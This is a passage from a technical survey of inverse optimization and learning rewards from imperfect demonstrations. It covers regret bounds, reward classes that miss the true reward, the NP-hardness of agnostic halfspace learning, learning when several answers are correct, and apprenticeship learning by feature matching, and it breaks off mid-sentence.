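The bounds so far compare losses, or compare rewards as measured by some member of the class. The following example, which is not from a published paper, shows why neither comparison is enough when the true reward is outside the class. A demonstrator repeatedly faces the menu {a, b, c} and always chooses a. The class contains only r1 and r2.

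| Reward | a | b | c | Best action | Loss when the demonstrator takes a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, world 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | a | 0 |
| True reward, world 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | a | 0 |
| r1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | c | 0.1 |
| r2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | b | 0.5 |

In world 1, r1 explains the demonstrator better than r2 does, with a suboptimality loss of 0.1 against 0.5. But a learner that acts on r1 takes c and earns 0, while one that acts on r2 takes b and earns 0.9. So minimising the loss selects the worst reward in the class.

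No other way of scoring the rewards would fix this. World 2 swaps the true values of b and c, so r1 becomes the better member. The demonstrator still takes a every time, so the data are identical in both worlds. A proper learner must act optimally for r1 or r2, so it takes b or c. If it takes b with probability p, it falls short of the best member by 0.9(1−p) in world 1 and by 0.9p in world 2. One of these is at least 0.45, however many demonstrations the learner has seen. Knowing that the demonstrator is perfect does not help, because that is true in both worlds.

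A learner that copies the demonstrator's choice of a earns 1 in both worlds and beats every member of the class. It can do this because it is not proper, as a is not optimal for r1 or r2. But copying repeats the demonstrator's mistakes and gives no guidance on a menu the demonstrator has never faced.

Gradient descent needs a convex class, and the class {r1, r2} isn't convex. If the learner may also use mixtures of the two, an equal mixture gives a, b and c the values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, which explains the demonstrator perfectly. But the problem can remain even when the class is convex. In the earlier menu {(3,0), (0,3), (1,1)}, the demonstrator chooses (1,1) and the class consists of the rewards w·x1 + (1−w)·x2. This class is convex, yet (1,1) is not optimal for any of its members. If the true reward gives (1,1) a value of 1, one of the other actions 0.9 and the remaining one 0, the learner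 again cannot tell from the demonstrator's choices which of the two is worth 0.9. A proper learner can therefore fall 0.45 short of the best member.

Gradient descent meets its guarantee here and still does badly. The weight w drifts to 1/2 and then moves back and forth across it, so the learner takes (3,0) about half the time and (0,3) the other half. Under every reward in the class, this behaviour earns 1.5 per round on average, while the demonstrator's choice earns only 1. But under the true reward, the learner earns 0.45 per round and the demonstrator earns 1.

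### The cost of a class that is slightly wrong

If the true reward is outside the class but close to it, the loss is limited. The next bound is also an original derivation. Suppose the true reward is linear with weights c*, and the nearest weights in the class, u, are at a Euclidean distance η. In each round,

⟨c*, x_t − x̂_t⟩ = ⟨u, x_t − x̂_t⟩ + ⟨c* − u, x_t − x̂_t⟩

The last term is at most ηK, because c* − u has length η and the two actions are at most K apart. Gradient descent keeps the sum of the other terms below DK√T. Therefore

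true regret against the demonstrator ≤ DK√T + ηKT

For example, suppose the true reward also puts a weight of 0.02 on a third attribute that the class ignores, and that D and K are still √2 and √5. After 5,000 rounds the two terms are equal, at about 224 each. After 500,000 rounds, the first is about 2,236 and the second about 22,361. Per round, the first term, which comes from learning, shrinks towards zero, while the second, which comes from using the wrong class, stays at about 0.045.

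The true reward does not have to be linear. If some member of the class is within η of the true reward on every action, the second term becomes 2ηT, by the same reasoning that bounded that member's suboptimality loss earlier.

The bound also limits the learner's regret against the best member of the class. That member cannot earn more than the optimum, which is Δ_T above what the demonstrator earned, so this regret is at most DK√T + ηKT + Δ_T. A proper learner can therefore compete with the best member when the demonstrator is nearly optimal and the class is nearly right. In the (1,1) example the demonstrator is optimal, but the nearest member of the class is off by 1.05 on some action, so the bound allows a large loss.

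The ηK term cannot be improved for proper learners. Suppose the true weights are (1, η) and the class contains the weights (w, 0) for w between 1 and 2, which all ignore the second attribute. The menu is {(0,0), (0,K)}, and the demonstrator takes (0,K), which has true reward ηK. Every reward in the class gives both actions a value of zero, so a proper learner that breaks the tie toward (0,0) loses exactly ηK. Gradient descent does not correct this, because each step raises the weight on the second attribute but projecting back onto the class resets it to zero.

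A better tie-breaking rule would solve the problem on that menu, but only because the tie is exact. Suppose instead that (0.01,0) replaces (0,0), with η = 0.1 and K = 2, and the other action is moved very slightly to keep the distance at 2. Every member of the class then ranks (0.01,0), which is worth 0.01, strictly above an action worth almost 0.2. Any proper learner loses about 0.19 per round against the demonstrator but nothing against the best member of the class, which selects the same action.

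### Counting wrong predictions

An observer who wants to predict behaviour may care only about how often a reward predicts the wrong action. The benchmark is then the lowest error rate of any reward in the class. The agnostic sample complexity is the number of demonstrations a learner needs to come within ε of that rate with confidence 1 − β.

For menus of two actions and a reward with d weights, the number of demonstrations required is of order (d + ln(1/β))/ε². When some reward fits, ε replaces ε². With 10 weights, 95 per cent confidence and an ε of one percentage point, the bound of Fatemi and colleagues requires about 2,600 demonstrations, while the agnostic formula gives 130,000 before its constant factor.

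The difference arises because a single demonstration can rule out a reward only if the right reward is never wrong. If every reward is sometimes wrong, the learner has to estimate and compare error rates. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) illustrates this with a demonstrator who gives the better of two answers only slightly more than half the time. Distinguishing a demonstrator who gives the better answer 51 per cent of the time from one who gives it 49 per cent of the time takes several thousand observations.

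Even with enough data, the learner has to find the reward with the fewest errors. When each menu has the form {x, −x}, a linear reward with weights c predicts x if ⟨c, x⟩ is positive and −x if it is negative. The demonstrator's choice is then a yes-or-no label on x, and the reward is a halfspace, a rule that labels points by which side of a flat boundary they lie on. Finding the reward with the fewest wrong predictions is therefore the same as finding the halfspace with the fewest wrong labels, a problem called agnostic halfspace learning when no halfspace fits perfectly.

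A short reduction shows that the problem is NP-hard. It starts from a map of towns and roads, where each town has its own attribute. The action e_i has 1 in town i's attribute and 0 elsewhere.

- For each town i, the demonstrator faces {e_i, −e_i} and takes −e_i. A reward predicts this only if its weight on town i is negative.
- For each road between towns i and j, the demonstrator faces {e_i + e_j, −e_i − e_j} and takes e_i + e_j. A reward predicts this only if the two weights have a positive sum, so at least one must be positive.

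If ties count as mistakes, a reward that predicts every road correctly must be wrong about at least one town on each road. For any set of towns that includes an end of every road, weights of 2 on those towns and −1 on the rest predict every road correctly and make one mistake for each town in the set. Getting a road wrong can't lower the total, because adding one of its ends to the set would replace that mistake with one about a town. The fewest possible mistakes therefore equals the size of the smallest such set. Finding that set is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. With three towns and a road between each pair, the smallest set has two towns, so every reward mispredicts at least two of the six choices.

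Approximate answers are also hard to find. Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra proved in 2006 that even if some halfspace labels 99 per cent of the examples correctly, it is NP-hard to find one that labels 51 per cent correctly. This applies to learners that must return a halfspace, as a proper learner does on these menus.

The suboptimality loss avoids this difficulty by changing the benchmark. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues compare it to the hinge loss, a convex function that classifiers minimise in place of the number of errors. On menus {x, −x} the connection is exact once a margin is added. If m is the margin, the augmented loss is

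max(0, m − 2⟨c, x_t⟩)

which is a hinge loss. Every wrong prediction has a loss of at least m. Gradient descent on this loss therefore makes at most (H + DK√T)/m wrong predictions, where H is the lowest total hinge loss in the class. This is an agnostic guarantee that a learner can achieve efficiently, but H/m can be much larger than the fewest possible mistakes, because a few high-stakes errors can dominate H, as they did the suboptimality loss in the earlier example.

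### When several answers are correct

Counting every departure from the demonstrator as a mistake is too strict if several actions are equally good. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) studies questions that each have a set of acceptable answers, as many prompts to a language model do. The learner makes a mistake only if its answer is outside the set. Each hypothesis in the paper's class assigns a set of answers to every question, so it is equivalent to a reward of 1 for answers in the set and 0 for all others.

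They define the learner's agnostic regret as

(rounds in which the learner's answer is unacceptable) − (rounds in which the best hypothesis gives the wrong set)

A hypothesis gives the wrong set in a round if it leaves out an acceptable answer or includes an unacceptable one. The benchmark is generous to the learner because every answer in a right set is acceptable, and some answers in a wrong set may be too.

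Joshi and colleagues compared the learner with the hypothesis that most often includes the demonstrated answer, and used that same hypothesis to judge the learner's answers. Pour and colleagues rejected both choices because such a hypothesis may also include many wrong answers. In the extreme case it includes every answer, like a constant reward, so any answer the learner gives counts as correct.

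The other alternative would count an error against a hypothesis only when its set includes an unacceptable answer. Pour and colleagues show that this makes the benchmark too hard to match. Suppose there are 100 possible answers and two hypotheses, one that accepts only answer 1 and one that accepts only answer 2. One hypothesis's answer is acceptable in every round. The only other acceptable answer is a random number from 3 to 100, and the demonstrator always gives that one. As in the three-action example, the data look the same whichever hypothesis is right, so the learner is wrong at least half the time on average, while the best hypothesis has no errors counted against it.

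A learner that sees only one acceptable answer per round cannot always match even their benchmark. Their counterexample has a single question, three possible answers and three hypotheses, each of which accepts a different pair of answers. If one of the hypotheses is always right, a learner can limit itself to one mistake in total. But in the agnostic case, where no hypothesis has to be always right, every learner's regret over T rounds can be at least T/9.

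In the proof, the demonstrator gives each of the three answers at random with equal probability. The learner never sees the acceptable sets, so an adversary can choose them without affecting the learner's behaviour. Let z be the answer the learner gives most often on average, which must be at least a third of the time. When the demonstrator gives z, the adversary makes z the only acceptable answer. Otherwise it makes the other two answers acceptable. The learner is then wrong two-thirds of the time when it gives z and one-third of the time when it gives anything else, so it makes at least 4T/9 mistakes on average over T rounds. The hypothesis that accepts the other two answers gives the wrong set only when the demonstrator gives z, which happens T/3 times on average. Over 900 rounds, the learner therefore averages at least 400 mistakes and the hypothesis averages 300.

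More feedback removes this linear regret. Let L be the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force when some hypothesis is always right and the learner receives that feedback.

| What the learner sees after answering | Agnostic regret, any class | Regret in the three-answer example |
|---|---|---|
| One acceptable answer | Can grow in proportion to T | At least T/9 |
| One acceptable answer, and whether its own answer was acceptable | Order √(L × number of answers × T log T) | Grows more slowly than T |
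| The whole acceptable set | Order √(L T log T) | At most log₂3, about 1.6 |

The constant in the last row comes from an algorithm that gives each hypothesis a weight and favours answers that heavily weighted hypotheses accept. The algorithm doubles a hypothesis's weight when the learner makes a mistake but the hypothesis had the right set, and halves it when the learner answers correctly but the hypothesis had the wrong set. A hypothesis's final weight is therefore 2 raised to the power of the learner's regret against it. Pour and colleagues show that the expected total weight never exceeds its starting value of 3, which limits the expected regret to log₂3.

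In these results, an adversary chooses the questions and answers. In *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) use the same benchmark for independent samples and find a similar divide. If there are finitely many possible answers and the learner sees the full set of acceptable answers to each question, a class that is learnable in the realizable case is also learnable in the agnostic case. If the learner sees only demonstrations, a class can be unlearnable even when one of its hypotheses is exactly right.

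In their example, all hypotheses but one accept answer 1 on every question, along with either 2 or 3 depending on the question. The remaining hypothesis accepts exactly 2 and 3 on every question. A learner that sees the full set of accepted answers for a single question can tell which kind of hypothesis is true, and can then give one fixed answer that is always right. But if the demonstrator never gives answer 1, the learner cannot tell which kind is true. It cannot safely answer 1, and it cannot predict whether 2 or 3 is acceptable on a new question.

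Hanneke and colleagues show that, in the realizable case, the number of demonstrations needed to learn a learnable class can grow like 1/ε^ℓ, where ε is the error rate and ℓ is the largest number of acceptable answers to a question. The number of full sets needed grows like 1/ε. For three acceptable answers and a 10 per cent error rate, this means 1,000 demonstrations compared with 10 full sets, before constants and logarithmic factors. The conditions that determine whether a class is learnable from demonstrations in the realizable case no longer determine this in the agnostic case.

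## How does regret grow with a demonstrator's mistakes?

Regret here means the learner's shortfall against the demonstrator's own actions, unless stated otherwise. If the true reward is a weighted sum of attributes and belongs to the class, gradient descent has regret of at most DK√T, whatever the demonstrator does. A true reward outside the class would add the separate regret derived in the last section. A perfect demonstrator's choices reveal more about the weights than arbitrary choices do, and a learner that uses this can have far smaller regret. The question is how much of that advantage remains when the demonstrator makes mistakes.

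### The error-free baseline

For a demonstrator who never makes mistakes, Bärmann and colleagues' regret bound grows like √T. In 2021, Sreenivas Gollapudi and colleagues reduced this to d ln T, where d is the number of attributes, by tracking the set of weights that fit every choice so far. Each round adds constraints to that set, so the time per round grows with T. Sakaue and colleagues achieved the same bound with a method whose time per round doesn't depend on T.

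Gollapudi and colleagues also proved a bound that doesn't depend on T, so the learner's total shortfall stays finite however long it runs. That bound grows exponentially with d, but other researchers have since proved finite bounds that grow only polynomially with d. Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, proved a bound of order d ln d for a special family of menus. Dewasurendra (2026), in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, reached order d for all menus, but with an enormous amount of computation. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, then achieved order d with about d² operations per round.

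The logarithm disappears because the learner shortens its steps differently. These methods keep a matrix that records which directions the learner has already explored, and the learner moves less along those directions. With a single attribute, the matrix is a number h, and round t adds about 1/h to the regret bound. If each round adds a constant to h, then h grows like t, and the sum of 1/t grows like ln T. Cai and colleagues' method instead adds an amount proportional to √h, so h grows like t², and the sum of 1/t² is finite.

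In autumn 2026, Sakaue (2026) proved a bound of order √d for a randomized learner in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* followed with a deterministic learner that runs in polynomial time. Suppose that weights and actions all have length at most 1, with 10 attributes and 10,000 rounds. Gradient descent then guarantees a regret of at most 400, Cai and colleagues' method 208, and the deterministic √d method about 40. The randomized bound is above six million because its constant is 2²¹. Regret in one round is at most 2, so that bound is trivial for the first three million rounds.

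The total shortfall can be finite even with infinitely many mistakes, if the mistakes get smaller fast enough. Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, shows that for menus of bounded whole-number actions with a unique best choice, the number of wrong predictions also has a limit that doesn't depend on T.

Sakaue and colleagues proved in 2025 that regret must be at least of order d, while the best upper bound is now of order √d. These results are consistent because they use different scales. Both rely on the same construction, in which each of d rounds tests one attribute whose weight is positive or negative with equal probability. Earlier rounds give no information about that weight's sign, so the learner is wrong half the time.

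- If weights and actions have length at most 1, each weight is ±1/√d and the two actions differ only in the sign of one attribute. A wrong choice costs 2/√d, so d rounds cost √d on average.
- Sakaue and colleagues instead fix the amount of reward at stake in a round and let the actions grow longer as d increases. Each round then costs a constant on average, and d rounds cost an amount proportional to d.

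With 100 attributes, the regret in the first version is 10. Making every action ten times as long raises the regret to 100 and also multiplies the √d upper bound by ten.

### The square-root bound

Now let the demonstrator take any action on the menu. Sakaue and colleagues prove that regret is at most of order

d ln T + √(Δ_T · d ln T)

where Δ_T is the sum of the demonstrator's suboptimality gaps. The learner does not need to know Δ_T.

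The proof follows one quantity. Let c* be the true weights, c_t the learner's weights, x̂_t the learner's action and x_t the demonstrator's. Define

a_t = ⟨c_t − c*, x̂_t − x_t⟩ = ℓ_t(c_t) + ⟨c*, x_t − x̂_t⟩

The two terms on the right are the learner's suboptimality loss and its regret in round t. Let S be the sum of a_t over all rounds, V the sum of a_t², and B the largest possible size of a_t. Losses are never negative, so S is at least the total regret, and any upper bound on S also bounds the regret.

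**Bounding S by V.** The online Newton step is a relative of gradient descent that keeps a matrix of explored directions. Sakaue and colleagues apply it to a substitute loss with learning rate s:

f_t(c) = −s⟨c_t − c, x̂_t − x_t⟩ + s²⟨c_t − c, x̂_t − x_t⟩²

This loss is zero at the learner's own weights and equals −s·a_t + s²·a_t² at the true weights. Over T rounds the learner's total therefore exceeds that of the true weights by sS − s²V. The squared term gives the loss curvature, which the online Newton step exploits to keep this excess below some L of order d ln T. Dividing by s gives

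S ≤ L/s + sV

The best learning rate is √(L/V), but nobody knows V in advance. MetaGrad, a method that Tim van Erven and Wouter Koolen introduced in 2016, gets around this by running about ln T copies of the online Newton step with different learning rates. It averages their weights and gives more influence to copies with a lower substitute loss. One of the rates is always close enough to the best. Up to a constant factor, this gives

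S ≤ √(LV) + BL

where the last term appears because s can't exceed 1/(5B).

**Bounding V by S and the demonstrator's gaps.** If the demonstrator never errs, a_t lies between 0 and B, so a_t² ≤ B·a_t and V ≤ BS. When the demonstrator errs, a_t can be negative while its square is still positive, and the inequality fails. To repair it, write

−a_t = ⟨c*, x̂_t − x_t⟩ − ⟨c_t, x̂_t − x_t⟩

The second product is never negative, because x̂_t is the best action under c_t. The first is the amount by which the learner's action beats the demonstrator's under the true reward, and this can't exceed the demonstrator's gap ℓ_t(c*). So whenever a_t is negative, its size is at most that gap. In every round, therefore,

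a_t² ≤ B·|a_t| ≤ B·a_t + 2B·ℓ_t(c*)

and summing gives V ≤ BS + 2BΔ_T.

For example, on the earlier menu {(2,0), (0,1)} with true weights (0.75, 0.25), a demonstrator might mistakenly take (0,1). A learner with weights (0.6, 0.4) takes (2,0). Its loss is 0.8 and its regret is −1.25, so a_t = −0.45. B is 3 in the two-menu example, so B·a_t is −1.35, while a_t² is about 0.2. The correction 2B·ℓ_t(c*) is 7.5, which is enough to restore the inequality.

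**Solving for S.** Substituting the bound on V into the MetaGrad bound gives

S ≤ √(BL·S) + √(2BL·Δ_T) + BL

S now appears on both sides, but only as a square root on the right, so it can't be very large. This argument is known as self-bounding. Since √(BL·S) is at most S/2 + BL/2, moving S/2 to the left and doubling gives

S ≤ 3BL + 2√(2BL·Δ_T)

With B constant and L of order d ln T, this is the stated bound.

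The many learning rates matter only when the demonstrator makes mistakes. With the single rate s = 1/(5B), the same steps give S ≤ 6.25BL + Δ_T/2, which is just as good when Δ_T is zero but grows linearly with Δ_T. Sakaue and colleagues call such a bound unsatisfactory because it grows linearly with T if the demonstrator keeps making even small mistakes.

### A simpler algorithm

MetaGrad has to maintain all its copies, and each copy must move its weights back into the class after a step, which typically takes about d³ operations. Sakaue (2026), in *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness*, obtains the same order of regret from one learner that never has to move its weights back. The learner keeps a vector z, which starts at zero, and a matrix A, which starts as a multiple λ of the identity. In each round it does the following:

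1. It sets its weights to −A⁻¹z.
2. It takes the best action under those weights.
3. It observes the demonstrator's action and computes the difference g = x̂_t − x_t.
4. It adds g to z and the matrix ggᵀ to A.

The weights can grow or shrink freely, because multiplying them by a positive number does not change the best action. They can also leave the original class. In the two-menu example with λ = 1, suppose the learner first takes (0,1) and the demonstrator takes (1,0). The weights become (1/3, −1/3), so the learner takes (2,0) from the second menu. The demonstrator then takes (0,1), and the weights become (−1/3, −1/3). The original class has no negative weights, so this learner is proper only for the larger class of all linear rewards.

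The proof is short. After T rounds the regret is −⟨c*, z⟩, which is at most √(c*ᵀAc*) times √(zᵀA⁻¹z) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The learner's action is the best under its own weights, so gᵀA⁻¹z is never positive. Each new difference therefore never reinforces the accumulated ones, and zᵀA⁻¹z stays below some H of order d ln T. The other factor squared is λ‖c*‖² plus the sum of the squared regrets in each round. The inequality that absorbed negative terms in the MetaGrad proof also works here, and bounds that sum by B·R_T + 2BΔ_T, where R_T is the regret and B is now the largest difference in true reward between two actions on a menu. Solving for R_T gives

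R_T ≤ BH + ‖c*‖√(λH) + √(2BΔ_T·H)

This bound has explicit constants, so it can be compared directly with gradient descent. The table again uses 10 attributes, 10,000 rounds, and weights and actions of length at most 1. With λ = 10, H is at most about 60. The second column leaves out all constants, so d ln T is about 92 there, and the square-root term is about 96 when Δ_T is 100 and about 303 when Δ_T is 1,000.

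| Δ_T | d ln T + √(Δ_T · d ln T) | Sakaue's bound with constants | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 144 | 400 |
| 100 | 188 | 299 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 396 | 634 | 400 |

Gradient descent has the better guarantee once Δ_T exceeds about 270, because its bound doesn't depend on the demonstrator. Ignoring constants, √(Δ_T · d ln T) is smaller than √T only if the demonstrator's average gap is below 1/(d ln T), which is about 0.011 here. The newer bounds therefore help mainly with nearly perfect demonstrators. MetaGrad gets most of both benefits, since its regret is also at most of order √T · ln ln T for any demonstrator.

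### Mistakes that never stop

Suppose the demonstrator's average gap stays at 0.1, so that Δ_T grows in proportion to T. Without constants, the square-root bound allows the learner to fall behind the demonstrator by 0.040 per round over 10,000 rounds. Over a million rounds this drops to 0.0039. In general, the bound divided by T is

d ln T/T + √(Δ · d ln T/T)

where Δ is the average gap, and both terms shrink to zero. A bound of Δ_T/2 would instead allow an excess of 0.05 per round forever. That doesn't prove that the learner would actually lag, but the bound can't rule it out.

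Sakaue and colleagues show that the same formula applies when the demonstrations are independent draws and the learner averages its weights. The expected suboptimality loss of the averaged weights then exceeds that of the true weights by at most this order. When the demonstrator is perfect, the excess falls like (ln T)/T, compared with 1/√T for gradient descent.

The regret bound is larger against the optimum because Δ_T is added to the total. After a million rounds with an average gap of 0.1, the bound per round is about 0.104, and almost all of that comes from the demonstrator. The earlier all-zeros example shows that a better algorithm can't always remove the demonstrator's contribution.

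### Other ways to measure mistakes

Δ_T is the total size of the demonstrator's mistakes. Other bounds depend on the number of rounds in which the demonstrator's action is not optimal (N in the table), or only on mistakes that mislead the learner. C in the table is a total violation, defined below.

| Source | Rewards and menus | Measure of mistakes | Order of the bound | Must the learner know the total? |
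|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakaue and colleagues | Linear, any menus | Δ_T | d ln T + √(Δ_T · d ln T) | No |
| Oki and Sakaue | Linear, M-convex menus | N | (N+1) d ln d | No |
| Cai and colleagues | Linear, any menus | C | d + C | Yes, an upper limit |
| *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* | Linear, any menus | C | √d + C | No |
| Dewasurendra | General classes, any menus | Δ_T | d + Δ_T, against the optimum | No |

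An M-convex menu is a set of whole-number actions with an exchange property. Suppose action x has more of one item than action y. Then y has more of some other item, such that x can swap one unit of the first for one of the second, y can do the reverse, and both results are still on the menu. For example, the menu could be every choice of three dishes from ten, or every set of roads that connects all the towns without a loop. An action on such a menu is optimal exactly when no single swap improves it, so a diner who picks dish 2 when they could have swapped it for dish 3 reveals that they value dish 2 more.

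Oki and Sakaue's learner collects these rankings and uses the centre of gravity of all weight vectors consistent with them as its weights. Whenever it predicts wrongly, the demonstrator's choice reveals a ranking that the centre violates. A theorem of Branko Grünbaum implies that the new ranking rules out at least 37 per cent of the remaining volume of weight vectors. That volume can't fall below the share that belongs to one complete ordering of the items. Ten items have about 3.6 million orderings, so the learner predicts wrongly at most 32 times if the demonstrator is perfect.

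A mistaken choice can add a false ranking, such as dish 3 above dish 2. If a later choice puts dish 2 above dish 3, the rankings form a cycle, and the learner discards them all and starts again. A cycle forms only if at least one choice since the previous restart was wrong, so N mistaken choices cause at most N restarts. A false ranking that never leads to a cycle does not raise the limit on wrong predictions. With 10 items and 100 mistaken choices, the learner predicts wrongly at most 101 × 33 = 3,333 times. The method needs all the true weights to differ, because a perfect demonstrator who values two items equally could also produce a cycle.

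Counting mistakes ignores their size. A demonstrator who loses 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds and one who loses 2 in each of 50 rounds both have a total loss of Δ_T = 100, but the first makes N = 10,000 mistakes and the second only 50. Sakaue and colleagues' bound is the same for both, while Oki and Sakaue's is useless for the first. Oki and Sakaue list finding a finite bound in terms of Δ_T for M-convex menus as an open problem.

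**Counting mistakes that mislead the learner.** Cai and colleagues notice that their proof doesn't need an optimal demonstrator, only one whose action is at least as good as the learner's under the true reward. Even large mistakes leave the bound unchanged until the learner's actions become better than the demonstrator's.

When the demonstrator does worse than the learner, the observed choice can push the weights in the wrong direction. Cai and colleagues measure this with a violation, which is |a_t| divided by the distance between the two actions when a_t is negative, and zero otherwise. C is the sum of these violations. If weights and actions have length at most 1 and the learner knows an upper limit on C, its regret is at most 28d + 12C.

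The learner needs to know that limit because its total movement is finite, for the same reason that its regret has no logarithm. The demonstrator's bad choices could move the weights so far from the truth that all the remaining steps together couldn't bring them back. The learner could then lose a constant amount in every round, even if the demonstrator never made another mistake. A learner that knows the limit takes smaller steps, so bad choices move it less. Halving the steps is enough to handle a C of order d.

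*Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* removes the need for a limit. Its learner also shortens its steps along explored directions, but it undoes each shortening once the weights have moved far enough from their values at the time. The paper's theorems cover only demonstrators who do at least as well as the learner. For the corrupted case, the conclusion reports a bound of order R√d + C for unknown C, where R is the greatest length of a weight vector in the class. This bound comes from the raw output of Colosseum, an AI system built on Gemini 4 that also found the main proof. The main text omits the extension, but the conclusion identifies the one step that changes. Carrying that change through the printed proof gives a regret of at most 13√d + 6C when R is 1. For 10 attributes and C = 100, this is about 640.

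C and Δ_T can differ widely in either direction. The inequality from the MetaGrad proof shows that a violation is at most the demonstrator's gap divided by the distance between the two actions, so C is at most Δ_T/m if any two actions on a menu are at least m apart. But C can be much larger than Δ_T when actions are very close together. Suppose the true weights are (1,0) and the demonstrator takes (0,0) from {(0,0), (0.01,0)}. The gap is 0.01. A learner with weights (0.1,0) takes the other action, and the violation is 0.9.

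For the opposite case, suppose the demonstrator takes (0,0) from {(0,0), (1,0)} in every round, with the same true weights, so Δ_T equals T. The learner may take (1,0) in the first round, a violation of size 1. The update then makes its first weight negative, and it copies the demonstrator from then on, so C never exceeds 1. C depends on the learner's actions as well as the demonstrator's.

If a demonstrator keeps making random slips, a learner that has found nearly the right weights will usually do better than the demonstrator in those rounds, and C will grow in proportion to T. A bound linear in C then allows the learner's average regret per round to stay above zero, but it also limits a stricter, one-sided total, which adds up the learner's losses relative to the demonstrator without subtracting its gains. In Sakaue and colleagues' regret, gains and losses cancel. A learner that loses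 0.1 in half the rounds and gains 0.1 in the other half has zero regret by their definition but a one-sided total of 0.05T. Cai and colleagues point out that some growth in proportion to C is unavoidable for their one-sided measure.

### Rewards that are not linear

Dewasurendra's bound covers many classes that the other methods can't handle, including rewards computed by neural networks of bounded size. For each accuracy level 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the learner picks a finite set of candidate rewards that contains a good approximation to every reward in the class. Each candidate votes for every action that is nearly optimal under it, and the learner takes the action whose votes have the largest total weight. After the demonstration, the learner raises the weight of candidates that did not vote for the learner's action and lowers the weight of those that did not vote for the demonstrator's.

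The demonstrator's action never has more votes than the learner's, so the total weight can't increase. A candidate close to the true reward gains weight whenever the learner makes a large mistake, and loses weight only when the demonstrator makes a fairly large one. Its weight can't exceed the total, which limits the learner's large mistakes in terms of the demonstrator's and the logarithm of the number of candidates. Adding these limits over all accuracy levels gives a bound of order d + Δ_T, where d is now the number of parameters that describe a reward.

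Unlike the other bounds, this one compares the learner with the optimum, where some dependence on Δ_T is expected. In the basic version the coefficient on Δ_T is more than 6. A refined version has, for any ε between 0 and 1, a bound of

(1+ε)Δ_T + order (d/ε) · ln(1/ε)

Subtracting Δ_T gives the regret against the demonstrator, which is at most εΔ_T plus the second term. Setting ε = √(d/Δ_T), a step the paper doesn't take, makes both terms of order √(dΔ_T), apart from a logarithm. So if the learner knew Δ_T in advance, this method would also give a bound that grows roughly as the square root of Δ_T, with no dependence on T. For d = 10 and Δ_T = 1,000, ε would be 0.1 and each term would be about 100 before the logarithm and the constants.

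The learner usually needs too much computation to be practical. The linear version keeps up to log₂T · (12T)^d weights by Kitaoka's count, which is nearly 10⁵² for d = 10 attributes and T = 10,000 rounds. The learner is also improper, because the action with the most votes may not be optimal for any single reward.

The method becomes practical when a single number describes the unknown reward, and Dewasurendra tested this case on MovieLens film ratings. A model with two hidden factors supplied the true reward for each of the ten users with the most ratings, and the learner had to find one number, the direction of the user's two-dimensional taste vector. In each of 256 rounds, the demonstrator chose the film with the highest actual rating from a menu of ten, which was not always the best film according to the model. On average, the learner finished 3.53 behind the optimum and the demonstrator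 finished 14.82 behind. An online learner that estimated the taste vector directly finished 7.74 behind.

The voting learner beat the demonstrator for all ten users. But the experiment counts every difference between a user's ratings and the fitted model as a mistake. Some of those differences may be real preferences that two factors can't represent, and in those cases following the model would give the user a worse film.

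## How many demonstrations are needed to match an imperfect demonstrator?

A learner can do as well as a demonstrator without finding a reward that explains the demonstrator's behavior. It looks for a policy that earns at least as much as the demonstrator under every reward in the class. If the true reward is in the class, the policy also earns at least as much under that reward, and the learner doesn't have to identify it. The last section bounded a learner's regret over a sequence of rounds. Here the learner gets a fixed sample of m demonstrations, and the question is how large m has to be.

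### Matching the demonstrator's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply this approach to tasks with many steps, such as driving. They point out that copying recorded actions would not work on a highway because the traffic differs each time. They assume that the reward of each state is a weighted sum of k features, with unknown weights w. For a policy π, let μ(π) be the vector of expected discounted feature totals, and let μ_E be the demonstrator's vector. The values of the two policies differ by ⟨w, μ(π) − μ_E⟩. If w has length at most 1, this difference can't exceed the distance between the two vectors, so a policy whose vector lies within ε of μ_E earns within ε of the demonstrator under every such reward.

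Their algorithm starts a list with an arbitrary policy and then repeats three steps:

1. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin.
2. It stops if that margin is at most ε.
3. Otherwise it computes an optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the list.

At the end, the learner mixes the listed policies by picking one at random at the start of each run. It sets the probabilities so that the mixture's vector is as close as possible to μ_E. The weights in step 1 only show where the learner still falls short, so they don't have to explain the demonstrator.

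Abbeel and Ng state that the demonstrator need not be optimal, and the geometry from the first section shows why. If no useful reward explains a demonstrator, the demonstrator's feature totals lie inside the solid of achievable vectors. Every point inside is a mixture of corners, and each corner is achieved by a policy that is optimal for some reward. So a mixture of these policies can reproduce the demonstrator's feature totals.

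With confidence 1 − β, the algorithm needs at most

2k ln(2k/β) / (ε(1−γ))²

demonstrations, where γ is the discount factor and each demonstration is a whole trajectory. For 100 features, γ = 0.9, 95 per cent confidence and an ε of 0.5, on a scale where the highest possible total is 10, that is about 660,000.

The guarantee depends on the units of the features. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) criticises it for tacitly assuming that the learner knows the right scale of each feature. Suppose the true reward puts a weight of 0.71 on a feature that the learner should have multiplied by 100. A mismatch of ε in the learner's units then lowers the true reward by 71ε.

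Matching also prevents the learner from doing much better than the demonstrator, because a policy with the demonstrator's feature totals performs nearly the same.

### A game against the reward

In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed that upper limit. They treat learning as a game in which the learner picks a mixture of policies and an opponent picks the reward. The class contains all non-negative weights that sum to one. The learner maximises its lead over the demonstrator, and the opponent minimises it:

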